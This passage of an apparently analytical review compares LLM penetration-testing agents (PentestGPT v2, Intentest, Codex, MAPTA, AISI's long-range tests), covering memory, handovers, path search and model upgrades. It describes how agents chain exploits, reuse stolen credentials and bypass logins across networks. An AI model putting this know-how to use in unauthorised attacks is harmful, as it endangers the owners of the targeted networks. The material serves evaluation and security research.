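| Structured store | Separate entries for things such as hosts, services and credentials | The agent may not look up the entry it needs |
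| Handover | A report that one agent leaves for a fresh one | The new agent has to find its bearings |

The 2024 study tested three additions to PentestGPT, using Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers first added a running summary, then replaced the task tree with a structured to-do list, and finally let the model retrieve passages from a public hacking reference. Each version kept the earlier changes.

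| Version | Tasks completed (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 9 |
| With running summary | 11 |
| With structured to-do list | 12 |
| With retrieved documents | 14 |

With the summary, the agent completed one more exploitation task on each of two machines. With the to-do list, it completed two more tasks on one machine but one fewer on the other. These differences are too small to rank the designs, since the researchers ran each version only once. The test is also weak evidence about recovery over a whole attack, because whenever the agent failed a task, the researchers gave it the correct commands and their outcome before it went on.

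PentestGPT v2 has a more elaborate store, with entries for hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities. At each step, the system gives the model the path that led there, the facts about the current target and short summaries of parallel lines of attack, rather than the full history. When it switches to another line, it records the status of the one it is leaving, the findings so far and what to try next, so it can return to that line hours later without repeating the work.

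In the 2026 workshop paper *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues tested handovers between agents. Their agent works with full access to raw output until it chooses to hand over or its conversation reaches a set length. A separate agent then writes a report on the current position, the network, the approaches tried and the parts of the target already explored. A new agent starts with this report and all earlier ones.

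The researchers ran the agent with and without handovers on 11 single-host challenges, twice each, using GPT-5.1 Codex mini.

| Result | Without handovers | With handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved in each run | 3 (27.3%) | 4 (36.4%) |
| Challenges solved at least once in two runs | 5 | 5 |
| Average steps in successful attempts | 82 | 102 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $0.27 | $0.37 |
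| Average cost of a failed attempt | $1.31 | $0.86 |

With handovers, the agent solved one more challenge in each run, but the same number at pass@2. The counts imply that the number of challenges it solved in both runs was three with handovers and one without. Handovers may therefore have made success more consistent without extending what the agent could solve. With so few challenges, the difference could also be chance.

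The cost saving is easier to believe. Both versions averaged about 176 steps per challenge, but handovers shorten the conversation, which makes each step cheaper, and the average cost fell by 32.4%. Counting failed attempts, the agent spent about $3.70 per success without handovers and $1.90 with them.

Successful attempts took about 20 more steps with handovers than without. Vangeli and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since the new agent has to reorient itself before making progress. Handovers may also have come too early. The length limit triggered 72% of them, and the researchers had set it at less than a tenth of the model's context window because they wanted handovers to occur in every challenge.

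The study doesn't report how often a fresh agent with a list of failed approaches tried something different, though such an agent seems well placed to do so. It also doesn't compare the handover with an ordinary running summary, so the benefit may come from shortening the context rather than from the handover.

### How a false entry spreads

Any lasting record, such as PentestGPT's task tree or CheckMate's list of facts, preserves mistakes along with findings. The agent rereads a stored false belief whenever it consults the record, whereas in an ordinary conversation the belief may drop out of the context with the messages that contained it.

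On one machine in the 2024 study, the model saw a list of programs that might offer higher privileges and added all of them to its to-do list. It kept working through them and ignored the researchers' corrections over five tries. Making the model quicker to remove tasks was not a simple solution, because it had also removed useful ones during tuning.

An agent may wrongly record that the accounts department's password belongs to the administrator. If it keeps a running summary, the model writes each new version from the last, so the false claim can survive while the name of the file that would expose it disappears. If a fresh agent takes over, it gets the claim in a report, without the conversation in which the mistake occurred. PentestGPT v2 also automatically passes a new credential to other lines of attack that might need it and can reopen abandoned ones, so one mislabelled password could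 revive several hopeless lines of attack at once.

PentestGPT v2 has some protection against this. It gives more weight to a login that has worked than to a guess, and it counts repeated failures against a path. Intentest, a 2026 system for attacking web applications, is stricter. It accepts a fact only after an action has verified it, and lets agents pursue only ideas that follow from verified facts. But its facts are permanent, so if the verification step misreads a result, there is no obvious way to correct the entry.

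Neither safeguard works well against deliberate deception. Deng and colleagues point out that a decoy server can present a convincing vulnerability. The evidence is real, but the belief the agent records from it is false and may lead it to follow the wrong attack path or set off an alarm.

### Storing a fact is not the same as using it

*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CheckMate's) describes Intentest, which stores its memory as a graph that links facts to "intents", the directions an agent could explore next. An intent starts from one or more facts and, if it succeeds, produces new facts. Several agents can work at once by reading and writing the same graph.

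Two further components affect what happens when an agent gets stuck. If a task runs out of time, the system stops the attack and has the model save any partial findings to the graph. A retrieval module also compares the current situation with a collection of earlier attacks and suggests what to try next, so the agent can use outside knowledge as well as its own findings.

The researchers tested Intentest on web challenges from hacking competitions. The percentages they reported correspond to 34 challenges, 12 of them hard. The most successful of the five comparison systems was VulnBot, a team of agents that share plain-text notes. Intentest and VulnBot both used DeepSeek V4 Pro, with at most 40 rounds per challenge.

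| Result | Intentest | Intentest without retrieval | VulnBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved (of 34) | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Hard challenges solved (of 12) | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Average rounds when successful | 7 | 11 | 23.6 |
| Average rounds when unsuccessful | 34 | 31 | 32.8 |

Removing the retrieval module didn't change which challenges Intentest could solve, but it nearly doubled the number of rounds on the hard ones it solved, from 9.4 to 18.3. In one medium challenge, the version without retrieval spent many rounds on a type of attack that the target's firewall kept detecting, before it switched to another approach and succeeded. The full version also started with attacks that didn't work, but moved on sooner. Both versions recovered, and retrieval mainly reduced the number of rounds this took.

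In one hard challenge, storing a fact was evidently not enough for the agent to use it. The target had leaked its source code, and both versions of the agent had the graph and discovered the leak early. Without retrieval, the agent didn't connect the leak with later steps and kept scanning pages that had no weakness. With retrieval, it compared the leaked code with the public version of the same software and found the relevant part.

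Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph determines which challenges Intentest can solve. They base this on the unchanged success rate without retrieval and on the large lead over VulnBot. But they never removed the graph, and VulnBot also differs in its agents, task scheduling and timeout handling. The lead is large enough that something in Intentest clearly works, but it could be the graph or any of these other differences.

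Failed attempts were similar in length, averaging 34 rounds for Intentest and 32.8 for VulnBot. Most of VulnBot's ended because it judged the goal out of reach, not because it ran out of rounds. The systems differed more clearly in how they succeeded. VulnBot took fewer rounds on the hard challenges it solved (20.7) than on the medium ones (26.3). Wang and colleagues suggest that it could solve a hard challenge only if it found the right path quickly. That would mean VulnBot rarely recovered from a wrong start on hard challenges, but the pattern rests on only three successes.

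Intentest's successes were so short that many probably needed little recovery, since seven rounds allow only a few wrong turns. This inference is tentative because a round may involve different amounts of work in different systems.

### Estimating whether a path is worth pursuing

PentestGPT v2 tries to make changing course a routine decision. Deng and colleagues argue that planning failures have a common cause: an agent can't tell, while it is working, whether a path needs three more steps or 30. Their system keeps a tree of possible attacks outside the model's context and estimates the difficulty of each path from four signals:

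- how many steps seem to remain before the goal,
- how strong the evidence for the path is,
- how much of the context window the run has used, and
- how often earlier attempts on the path have succeeded.

The system goes ahead with the exploit if a path looks easy and gathers more information first if it looks difficult. For paths in between, the language model decides. The system abandons a path that still looks very difficult after several attempts, but can return to it if it finds a missing credential elsewhere.

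The model is poor at predicting the number of remaining steps. In a pilot study on 50 run logs, its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average. They were better at ranking paths, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect). PentestGPT v2 therefore uses the estimates only to compare paths.

On a practice machine called Falafel, this changed how the agent responded to failure. The original PentestGPT obtained a scrambled administrator password and tried to crack it. After 47 failed attempts, its context was so degraded that it never reconsidered what kind of password it had. PentestGPT v2 also started by trying to crack the password, but as the failures accumulated, its difficulty estimate rose and it looked for other ways to log in. It then retrieved a document from its knowledge base about a flaw in how the website compared passwords, and used that flaw to log in without cracking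 anything.

This is a clear case of meaningful adaptation, since the agent dropped its original strategy and used new evidence to choose another. But the difficulty estimate only caused the agent to look elsewhere. The agent also needed the document and, later, its memory, which kept the credentials for the remaining stages.

Any rule for abandoning a path can make the agent give up too early or too late. Deng and colleagues tested several settings on 30 earlier run logs. Under the strictest setting, the agent wrongly abandoned 8.4% of paths and wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones. Under the most lenient, it wrongly abandoned only 1.2% but wasted 6.9 attempts. The agent completed the most sub-tasks under the setting they chose, which fell between these two, though the advantage was only about two percentage points. In a related test, increasing the penalty on difficult paths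 made the agent backtrack more, but the share of sub-tasks it completed rose and then fell, so frequent backtracking is not in itself a sign of good recovery.

### What the components add

Deng and colleagues tested the parts of PentestGPT v2 by adding them one after another to a simple agent with a command line. All versions used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Version | XBOW tasks solved | Machines fully controlled (of 13) | GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) |
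|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With search control | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory (full system) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The 85% on XBOW is the best of three trials, and the average was 83%.

The tool layer gave the largest gain on XBOW. It checks the model's input before a tool runs and standardizes the tool's output, so it should mainly prevent low-level errors. It also tries another tool when the preferred one fails, so some of the gain may come from the layer, rather than the model, recovering from failures. It made no difference on GOAD, which fits Deng and colleagues' view that planning and lost information matter more in longer attacks.

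Search control and memory each added one host on GOAD. The full system compromised the same four hosts in all three trials, so the total isn't the result of one lucky run. But with only five hosts on one network, a component that happens to suit one of them can look generally useful. Deng and colleagues say that the fourth host required the agent to retain credentials, so memory plausibly helped there. On the fifth, the agent identified the right attack but ran out of tokens before carrying it out.

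The components were added in a fixed order, which obscures how they interact. Suppose that search control and memory do nothing alone but add 17 points together. Whichever was added first would appear useless, and the second would appear to add all 17 points. In the real test, search control added nine points on XBOW before memory was present, so it has some value without memory. The results don't show what memory would add without search control.

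Persistent memory and search control probably interact. Search control reopens abandoned paths when the agent finds new credentials, which works better if the memory reliably keeps them. The memory, in turn, uses the agent's position in the attack tree to choose which facts to show the model. Deng and colleagues report four of the eight possible combinations of the three components.

Huang and colleagues added each of five functions separately, rather than in a fixed order, to three agents (AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal). The first row below gives the share of sub-tasks each agent completed without additions, and the other rows give the gains in percentage points.

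| Addition | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages between modules | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks for unnecessary or repeated actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Adaptive planning, which lets an agent revise its plan after a partial failure, gives the largest gain for two of the three agents. In both, the gain is much larger than the gain from shared memory. Taken at face value, this would be good evidence that error recovery helps.

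However, for each of the three agents, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate experiments would be unlikely to produce this by chance, particularly since the functions overlap. Shared memory and messages between modules, for instance, should prevent some of the same failures. The paper lists 100% as a "maximum", but its main text describes no run with all five functions together. The gains may divide up each agent's failures by supposed cause instead of measuring what each function achieved.

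The starting rates are also puzzling. For the three language models without a modular scaffold, the overall rate is the simple average of the rates in seven task categories. The same calculation gives about 46% for AutoAttacker, 69% for PentestGPT and 73% for PenHeal. These are 20 to 27 points above the rates in the table. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the results can't support a ranking of memory, planning and the other functions.

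### A hard path abandoned, and a live competition

PentestGPT v2 failed on only one of the 13 machines in the PentestGPT benchmark. The machine, PlayerTwo, runs a game service with its own communication protocol that has no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service and began testing how it responded to unusual input. Three attempts failed, the model couldn't estimate how many steps remained, and the difficulty estimate rose quickly. The system then abandoned this path, although it was the correct one.

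The search control worked as designed, but as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, it can't distinguish a hopeless path from a merely unfamiliar one, because both produce early failures, weak evidence and uncertain predictions. On Falafel, repeated failure was a good reason to try something else, but on PlayerTwo the agent needed to keep the same goal and learn more about the protocol. Both responses would count as meaningful adaptation, and a difficulty score doesn't indicate which one a situation requires.

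The machines in that benchmark are old enough to have public solutions, which the models may have seen in training. Deng and colleagues therefore also entered PentestGPT v2 in a HackTheBox competition that ran from May to August 2025. Its 13 machines were new, and their solutions were not published until the competition ended. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the system completed 10 of them and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants.

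| Difficulty | Machines completed |
|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 |
| Medium | 4 of 4 |
| Hard | 2 of 3 |
| Insane | 0 of 2 |

On the other three machines, the system exhausted its search without finding a workable attack. Deng and colleagues compare these failures to PlayerTwo: if neither the knowledge base nor the model contains information about a type of vulnerability, better search doesn't help because there are no useful options to select.

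The competition is good evidence that the whole system can solve unfamiliar machines. It is much weaker evidence that memory or search control helped, because Deng and colleagues report no run of Opus 4.1 on the same machines without those components.

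## Plain agents as controls, and what stronger models change

The HackTheBox competition did not include a control run of the same model without the scaffold, and claims about scaffolds often lack one. Researchers tend to run a new scaffold on a recent model and compare its scores with the published scores of older scaffolds on older models. The difference in scores cannot be attributed to the scaffold, because any part of it could come from the model.

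In Deng and colleagues' tests on the XBOW web tasks, the original PentestGPT solved 27% of the tasks on GPT-4o, and PentestGPT v2 solved 91% on Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. But the original PentestGPT solved 54% when it also ran on Opus 4.5. On these figures, the newer model accounts for 27 of the 64 percentage points gained and the newer scaffold for 37. This split is provisional because Deng and colleagues report no run of PentestGPT v2 on GPT-4o. If it had scored 40% there, it would be just as reasonable to credit the scaffold with 13 points and the model with 51.

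In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compare two generations of PentestGPT. A version of the original, running on the open model Kimi K2.5 with a person entering its commands, solved one of three practice machines. The project's newer autonomous agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three in every trial. The model, scaffold, memory and human role all changed at once, so Lovelace and colleagues treat the result as a description of progress and don't assign a cause. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also compares results across several changes at once. Participants who used chatbots from August 2025 found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult, even with eight hours, whereas non-experts can now solve them all with a coding agent. Both the models and the software around them had changed.

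### A plain agent on the same model

A plain agent makes a better control than a bare model because it already has the general agent loop. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, had already reported results for such an agent in 2024. Using only prompting, ordinary tools and multiple attempts, it reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles at roughly high-school level. Earlier studies had reported 29% and 72%. The agent solved many of the puzzles in one or two turns, so an elaborate scaffold could have added little.

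Dhakal and colleagues applied the idea to the 104 XBOW tasks in July 2026. They ran three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) on GPT-5, twice each, with a limit of $0.75 per task.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Solved in either run | Solved in both runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

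Even plain agents evidently differ a lot. OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring earlier on many of the tasks they failed, and Dhakal and colleagues note that this left them fewer chances to recover from early dead ends. That may explain part of Codex's lead, but the researchers didn't count recoveries, and Codex may also have benefited from running on the OpenAI models it was designed for.

Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding security instructions to Codex. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in two runs with a detailed prompt for each task, and 60 and 68 with a change to the whole system prompt. Both versions cost more than the default. The study tested only two prompts, but it found no sign that telling a general agent to behave like a penetration tester makes it better at penetration testing.

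They then compared Codex's scores with those published for MAPTA (David and Gervais's team of agents) and PentestGPT v2, using the closest available model in each case.

| System | Model | Published score | Codex, average of two runs | Gap | Codex, pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

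Both security scaffolds beat a single run of the plain agent, though by much less than they beat the systems in their own papers. The size of the gap depends heavily on which plain agent is used. Pi averaged 50% on GPT-5, so with Pi as the control, MAPTA's lead would have been 27 points.

Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT v2, so budgets, settings and targets differed. About 40 of the XBOW targets needed repairs before they would run on the researchers' machines. If the earlier studies left some targets broken, those studies' scores are too low and the real gaps are larger.

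MAPTA also cost less, averaging $0.206 per task compared with $0.266 for Codex. However, its coordinator worked alone in these tests, so delegating work to specialists can't explain the higher score or the lower cost. Its tools, instructions or run limits are more likely causes, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### How much of PentestGPT v2's lead remains

PentestGPT v2's 85% comes from its best run, although a caption in Deng and colleagues' paper describes the results as means. Codex's 79.8% is an average, so it is fairer to compare it with PentestGPT v2's average of 83%. The gap is then about three points, or three tasks, while the two Codex runs on GPT-5.2 differed from each other by two tasks.

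Dhakal and colleagues treat a gap of more than 5 and up to 15 points as a sign that the scaffold may help, and a gap of up to 5 as practically a tie. The correction moves PentestGPT v2 from the first category to the second. The reported costs are weak evidence of which system is cheaper, because PentestGPT v2's $0.18 per task is a median and Codex's $0.49 is an average. A few expensive failures can raise an average without affecting the median, and Codex spent an average of $1.43 on failed tasks and $0.25 on solved ones.

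PentestGPT v2's ablation starts from a version that scores well below an ordinary coding agent. With its tool layer, search control and memory removed, the system solved 54% of the tasks on GPT-5.2. Codex, a coding agent with none of these components, solved 79.8% on the same model, 26 points more. Adding the components to the stripped-down version raised its score by 31 points.

Some of the 26-point gap may come from differences between the studies. Dhakal and colleagues limited GPT-5.2 to $1.50 per task and used repaired targets, and the reasoning settings may have differed. Broken targets can explain only a little of the gap. PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the tasks with Opus 4.5, so at most 9% of them were unsolvable if Deng and colleagues used the same copy of XBOW throughout.

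More likely, the ablation's baseline was weak. It consisted of a command line, a prompt that had the model react to each result, and a context that dropped older material as it filled up. An agent like that has trouble remembering what it found, so part of the measured benefit of adding memory may come from fixing a problem that a better general agent wouldn't have.

Dhakal and colleagues suggest that a coding agent can handle web tasks without a separate memory by writing a script, in which variables hold the login details and each stage of the attack is a function that passes its output to the next. If a stage fails, the agent reads the error, edits the script and runs it again. A plain agent on a recent model can therefore repair many low-level errors, so a tool layer that prevents them would add less to Codex than the 14 points it added to the stripped-down system. Nobody has tested this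 directly by adding PentestGPT v2's components to Codex one at a time.

### What a second run adds

With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 of 104 tasks in each of two runs. It solved 59 tasks in both runs, 11 in only the first, 11 in only the second, and 23 in neither.

A restart effect best explains these 22 tasks, since the second run started with no knowledge of the first and may have begun with a different guess about the weakness. An agent stuck on a false theory has to give it up to recover, but a fresh run starts without that theory and without any useful findings from the earlier run.

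The number of uncertain tasks is probably well above 22. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, two runs will give different results half the time. At any other chance, they will differ less often. The 22 split results therefore probably come from at least about 44 tasks on which the agent could either succeed or fail.

Restarting the plain agent helped about as much as MAPTA's scaffold did. A second run raised the plain agent's total from 70 to 81 tasks, and MAPTA solved 80. An agent can therefore gain ten tasks without getting better at recovering from errors, so the size of MAPTA's gain is weak evidence about whether its scaffold improves recovery. The similar totals also don't show that MAPTA works by restarting.

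Pass@2 gives the plain agent two chances at each task, so comparing it with MAPTA's single run favours the plain agent. A fair comparison would need pass@2 for MAPTA and PentestGPT v2 as well, and would need to include cost. Two complete Codex runs cost about $55, against $21 for MAPTA's single run. Repeating only the 34 failed tasks would reduce the plain agent's total to about $45, assuming each repeat cost as much as an average failure.

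Repeating only the failures also requires knowing which runs failed. This is easy on XBOW, because a failed run produces no flag. In a real penetration test, an agent that finds no way in may have missed one, or there may not be one.

### Newer models in the same plain agent

Dhakal and colleagues then kept Codex the same and changed the model. The numbers of split results below follow from their totals.

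| Model | Average of two runs | Solved in either run | Solved in only one run | Cost limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 | 22 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 | 18 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 | 6 | $5.00 |

The average rose 25 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, far more than either scaffold's lead over the plain agent. The GPT-5.5 average exceeded the 91% that PentestGPT v2 reached on Opus 4.5, though this is another comparison in which both the model and the scaffold differ.

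The higher cost limit doesn't explain the rise. GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less per task, and 93 for $1.50 or less. The older models solved 81 and 92 under those limits, even with two runs combined. However, newer models may have learned in training how to solve these public tasks.

Restarting helped less as the model improved. With a second run, Codex solved about 11 more tasks on GPT-5, nine more on GPT-5.2 and three more on GPT-5.5. The gain from a specialised scaffold is limited in the same way. If a plain agent fails on eight tasks, a scaffold can solve at most eight more. XBOW is therefore no longer much use for evaluating scaffolds on the best models.

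GPT-5.5 may have made fewer mistakes rather than recovered from more of them. Over two runs it used 103 million tokens, compared with 289 million for GPT-5.2, and its median time per task was 54 seconds instead of 106. An agent that succeeded mainly by recovering from dead ends would tend to need longer runs. But part of the drop in tokens comes from fewer long failures, and the median time also depends on how fast each model generates text.

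### Do older scaffolds converge?

Deng and colleagues ran five older security scaffolds (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise) on XBOW with several models, and report that the differences between the scaffolds shrank as the models improved. They later dropped Cochise, which they consider too specialised for a fair comparison. Cochise never scored highest or lowest on XBOW, so leaving it out of the last two rows doesn't narrow the range of scores.

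| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap | Gap relative to lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 39% | 12 points | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 49% | 9 points | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 52% | 9 points | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 50% | 61% | 11 points | 22% |

The relative spread between the systems' scores halved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, mostly because every score went up. The absolute gap fell only from 12 points to 9, and it was back to 11 on GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Choosing the best system would therefore still gain about as many solved tasks as it did with GPT-4o.

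Deng and colleagues argue that the older designs mostly compensated for weaknesses that models have since outgrown: summaries for short context windows, separate roles for poor instruction-following, and retrieved documents for a lack of knowledge about security tools. One of their experiments supports the last point. PentestGPT's score rose from 27% to 38% when they gave it missing tool documentation and usage instructions. Switching to GPT-5 without that addition brought a slightly larger gain, to 42%.

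The stripped-down version of PentestGPT v2, which has little more than a command line, is stronger evidence than the shrinking spread because it was tested in the same study as four of the older scaffolds. On GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, it solved 54% of the XBOW tasks, compared with 53% for PentestGPT, 50% for AutoPT, 56% for VulnBot and 61% for PentestAgent. With this model, two of the four scaffolds did no better than the stripped-down agent, and the best was only seven points ahead.

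Codex averaged 67.3% on GPT-5, while the older scaffolds scored between 40% and 49%. Even Pi averaged 50%. The studies used different settings, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. Still, the results suggest that the older scaffolds don't help a recent model much on short web attacks. Some may even make it perform worse by restricting what it can do or splitting up its context.

### Longer attacks

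The convergence is much less clear outside XBOW. On the 13 practice machines of the PentestGPT benchmark, Deng and colleagues say the range narrowed from 4–6 machines on GPT-4o to 7–8 on GPT-5. But that excludes Cochise, which stayed at four and would widen the GPT-5 range to 4–8. On the five-host GOAD network, the older systems compromised no hosts or one on GPT-4o, and one or two on GPT-5. The gap was one host both times, but all the systems did too badly for it to be much larger.

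PentestGPT v2 compromised four GOAD hosts, while its stripped-down version compromised two using the same model. This is the best sign in these studies that a scaffold can still help a newer model in a long attack. But the stripped-down version was a weak control on XBOW and may have been a weak control on GOAD too. Dhakal and colleagues tested plain coding agents only on web tasks, so there is no Codex result on GOAD for comparison.

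#### Company networks without a toolkit

In Anthropic's 2025 tests on ten emulated company networks, no model could complete a multistage attack on any network without Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest, stealing a single file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly improved on this, succeeding in two of five trials on the Equifax network in results reported in early 2026.

In one of these attacks, Anthropic reports, Sonnet 4.5 identified the web application from its scan, recalled a well-known vulnerability from 2017, and wrote a working exploit for it. It then found credentials on the web server and used the server to reach the databases. Incalmo had given Sonnet 3.5 a ready-made exploit, while Sonnet 4.5 had the same knowledge from training. The improvement on this network seems to have come largely from avoiding errors, since Anthropic's account mentions no dead end that the model had to escape.

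However, Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in the 2026 tests. The older model with Incalmo had also been more thorough on the Equifax network, where it reached all 48 databases, while the account of Sonnet 4.5's attack mentions at least two.

#### Extra memory and a longer target

Lovelace and colleagues tested whether a strong model in an autonomous scaffold would benefit from more memory. The newer PentestGPT agent already keeps every observation in a database, but its planner receives only a selection of them at each step. The researchers added notes on the parts of the target the agent had already examined, and the planner could consult these notes before ordering more exploration.

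With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent solved all three practice machines with or without the notes. On Tr0ll, it averaged 6.3 planning decisions with the notes and 9.0 without them. The researchers don't credit the notes with this difference, because the agent never repeated a search with the same objective in either condition, so there was no forgetting to prevent. On another machine, otherwise similar runs without notes cost between $1.84 and $10.28, so a difference like the one on Tr0ll could easily arise by chance in three trials.

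The notes even caused a new kind of failure. At first, the component that carried out tasks could read them too, and it sometimes used up its limited turns reading them. In one case, this left it one step short of full control of the machine. The researchers then gave only the planner access to the notes.

Tests on short targets can't show whether memory matters once a planner can no longer see something it saw earlier. Lovelace and colleagues therefore ran Claude Opus 5 without the notes three times on Enigma, a longer HackTheBox machine. All three runs reached the limit of 60 decisions without getting a foothold. Each consisted almost entirely of exploration (24 to 26 tasks) and testing (27 to 32 tasks). Two of the final records contained no exploitation attempts, although one of those runs had lost such a task when the target crashed and the researchers had to restore it.

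The planner never set two tasks with exactly the same objective, but it kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller questions. Lovelace and colleagues interpret this as a planning problem rather than forgetting. Using a stronger model had therefore not removed the difficulty of deciding when to stop exploring and commit to an attack. But this scaffold makes its planner choose one small task at a time from a limited view of the run, which could encourage this behaviour. They didn't test Opus 5 on the same machine with a plain coding agent, so the cause may be the model, the scaffold or the combination.

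#### A 32-step attack with a simple agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more success with long attacks, using a fairly simple scaffold. Its test network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original evaluation used a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with ordinary and additional security tools. The agent had some memory through context compaction, a form of running summary that condenses earlier parts of a long run, but it had no specialist team or attack-tree search.

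In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos also completed AISI's other test network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

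A strong model can evidently get through a long attack without an elaborate security scaffold. The conditions were favourable, since the agents began with access to the network, faced no active defenders and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that results kept improving with more tokens up to that limit, so some failed runs probably ran out of tokens while there were still approaches left to try.

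A better scaffold may still help. AISI thinks its simple agent understates what models can do on its shorter cyber tasks, where AISI also limits them to 2.5 million tokens. Neither report compares the simple agent with a specialised one on The Last Ones.

The results also don't show what the stronger models do better. If every step carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model that finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts would have a 3.7% chance of such an error per step, and one that finished in six of ten would have a 1.6% chance. With only ten attempts each, some of that difference may be luck. If the difference is real, it could come from fewer errors or better recovery, as in the toy model.

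## Studies of run logs: which errors occur and whether agents adapt

A run's log contains the agent's actions and their results in order, so readers can often tell whether the agent avoided an error or made it and then fixed it. Several research groups have read such logs, though mostly from failed runs.

### Type A and Type B failures in 200 runs

For their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues collected 200 logs of failed runs, 40 from each of the five older scaffolds they had tested. Two researchers independently labelled each failure as Type A (tools or knowledge) or Type B (planning or tracking the attack), and settled their disagreements by discussion.

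| Type | Pattern | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| B | Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| B | Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| B | Failing to connect the stages of an attack | 12% |

Overall, Type A made up 42% of the failures and Type B 58%, but the proportions varied greatly with the length of the attack. Type A accounted for 68% of failures on the short XBOW web tasks, while Type B accounted for 79% on the five-host GOAD network.

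The overall split therefore depends on the mix of targets. If logs had been sampled in proportion to the number of targets in each test set, about 85% would have come from XBOW, and Type A would have made up at least 58% of all failures. The sample must have given more weight to long attacks, so Type B's 58% share of failures in the sample is not a general rate.

Deng and colleagues say that better tooling resolves Type A failures but not Type B failures. Their own tests suggest that it resolves only some of the failures they count as Type A. Adding the missing tool documentation to PentestGPT on GPT-4o removed 15% of its XBOW failures, far short of the 68% counted as Type A. The complete tool layer of PentestGPT v2, tested on a newer model, removed 30%. Many runs that fail for lack of a tool would probably fail for another reason if the agent had the tool.

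The paper also reports that giving agents a running estimate of each path's difficulty, as PentestGPT v2 does, cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. This would be the most direct evidence that a component can reduce planning failures, but the claim appears only in the introduction, with no table and no account of which agents the researchers changed or how many runs they repeated.

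The two new rates can't be shares of the remaining failures, because 42% and 27% add up to only 69%. They would make sense as shares of the original failures if the other 31% became successes. An effect of that size is plausible. In the ablation of PentestGPT v2, adding search control, which includes the difficulty estimate, cut failures on XBOW from 32% of tasks to 23%, a 28% reduction.

### Which of these failures involve recovery

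Type B errors include more than failed recovery and can occur at several points in a run. An agent that commits too early to one path makes a planning error before anything has failed, and this becomes a recovery problem only if the agent stays on the path after it stops working. An agent that keeps exploring and never attacks may not have met a failure. Forgetting a password is an error that can also block recovery later.

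Type A failures can also involve poor recovery from low-level errors, as when an agent sends a malformed command, receives a clear error message and never corrects the command.

Deng and colleagues chose only failed runs and counted only the problems that explained the failure, so the 200 logs can't be used to calculate a recovery rate for either type of error. Suppose an agent makes 100 syntax errors and fixes 95 of them, and also takes five wrong paths and abandons none of them. If each error it doesn't recover from ends a run, the count is five failures for each type, even though the agent recovers far more often from syntax errors.

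The reduction from 58% to 27% could also come from fewer early commitments or from better recovery, since the difficulty estimate can prompt the agent to explore more and to leave a failing path.

### Backtracking and changes of path

Deng and colleagues come closer to measuring recovery by comparing how the original PentestGPT and PentestGPT v2 searched for a way into the 13 practice machines.

| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
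|---|---|---|
| Paths explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Backtracking rate | 8% | 34% |
| Depth before a pivot | 12.4 steps | 5.1 steps |
| Successful pivots | 0.4 | 2.6 |

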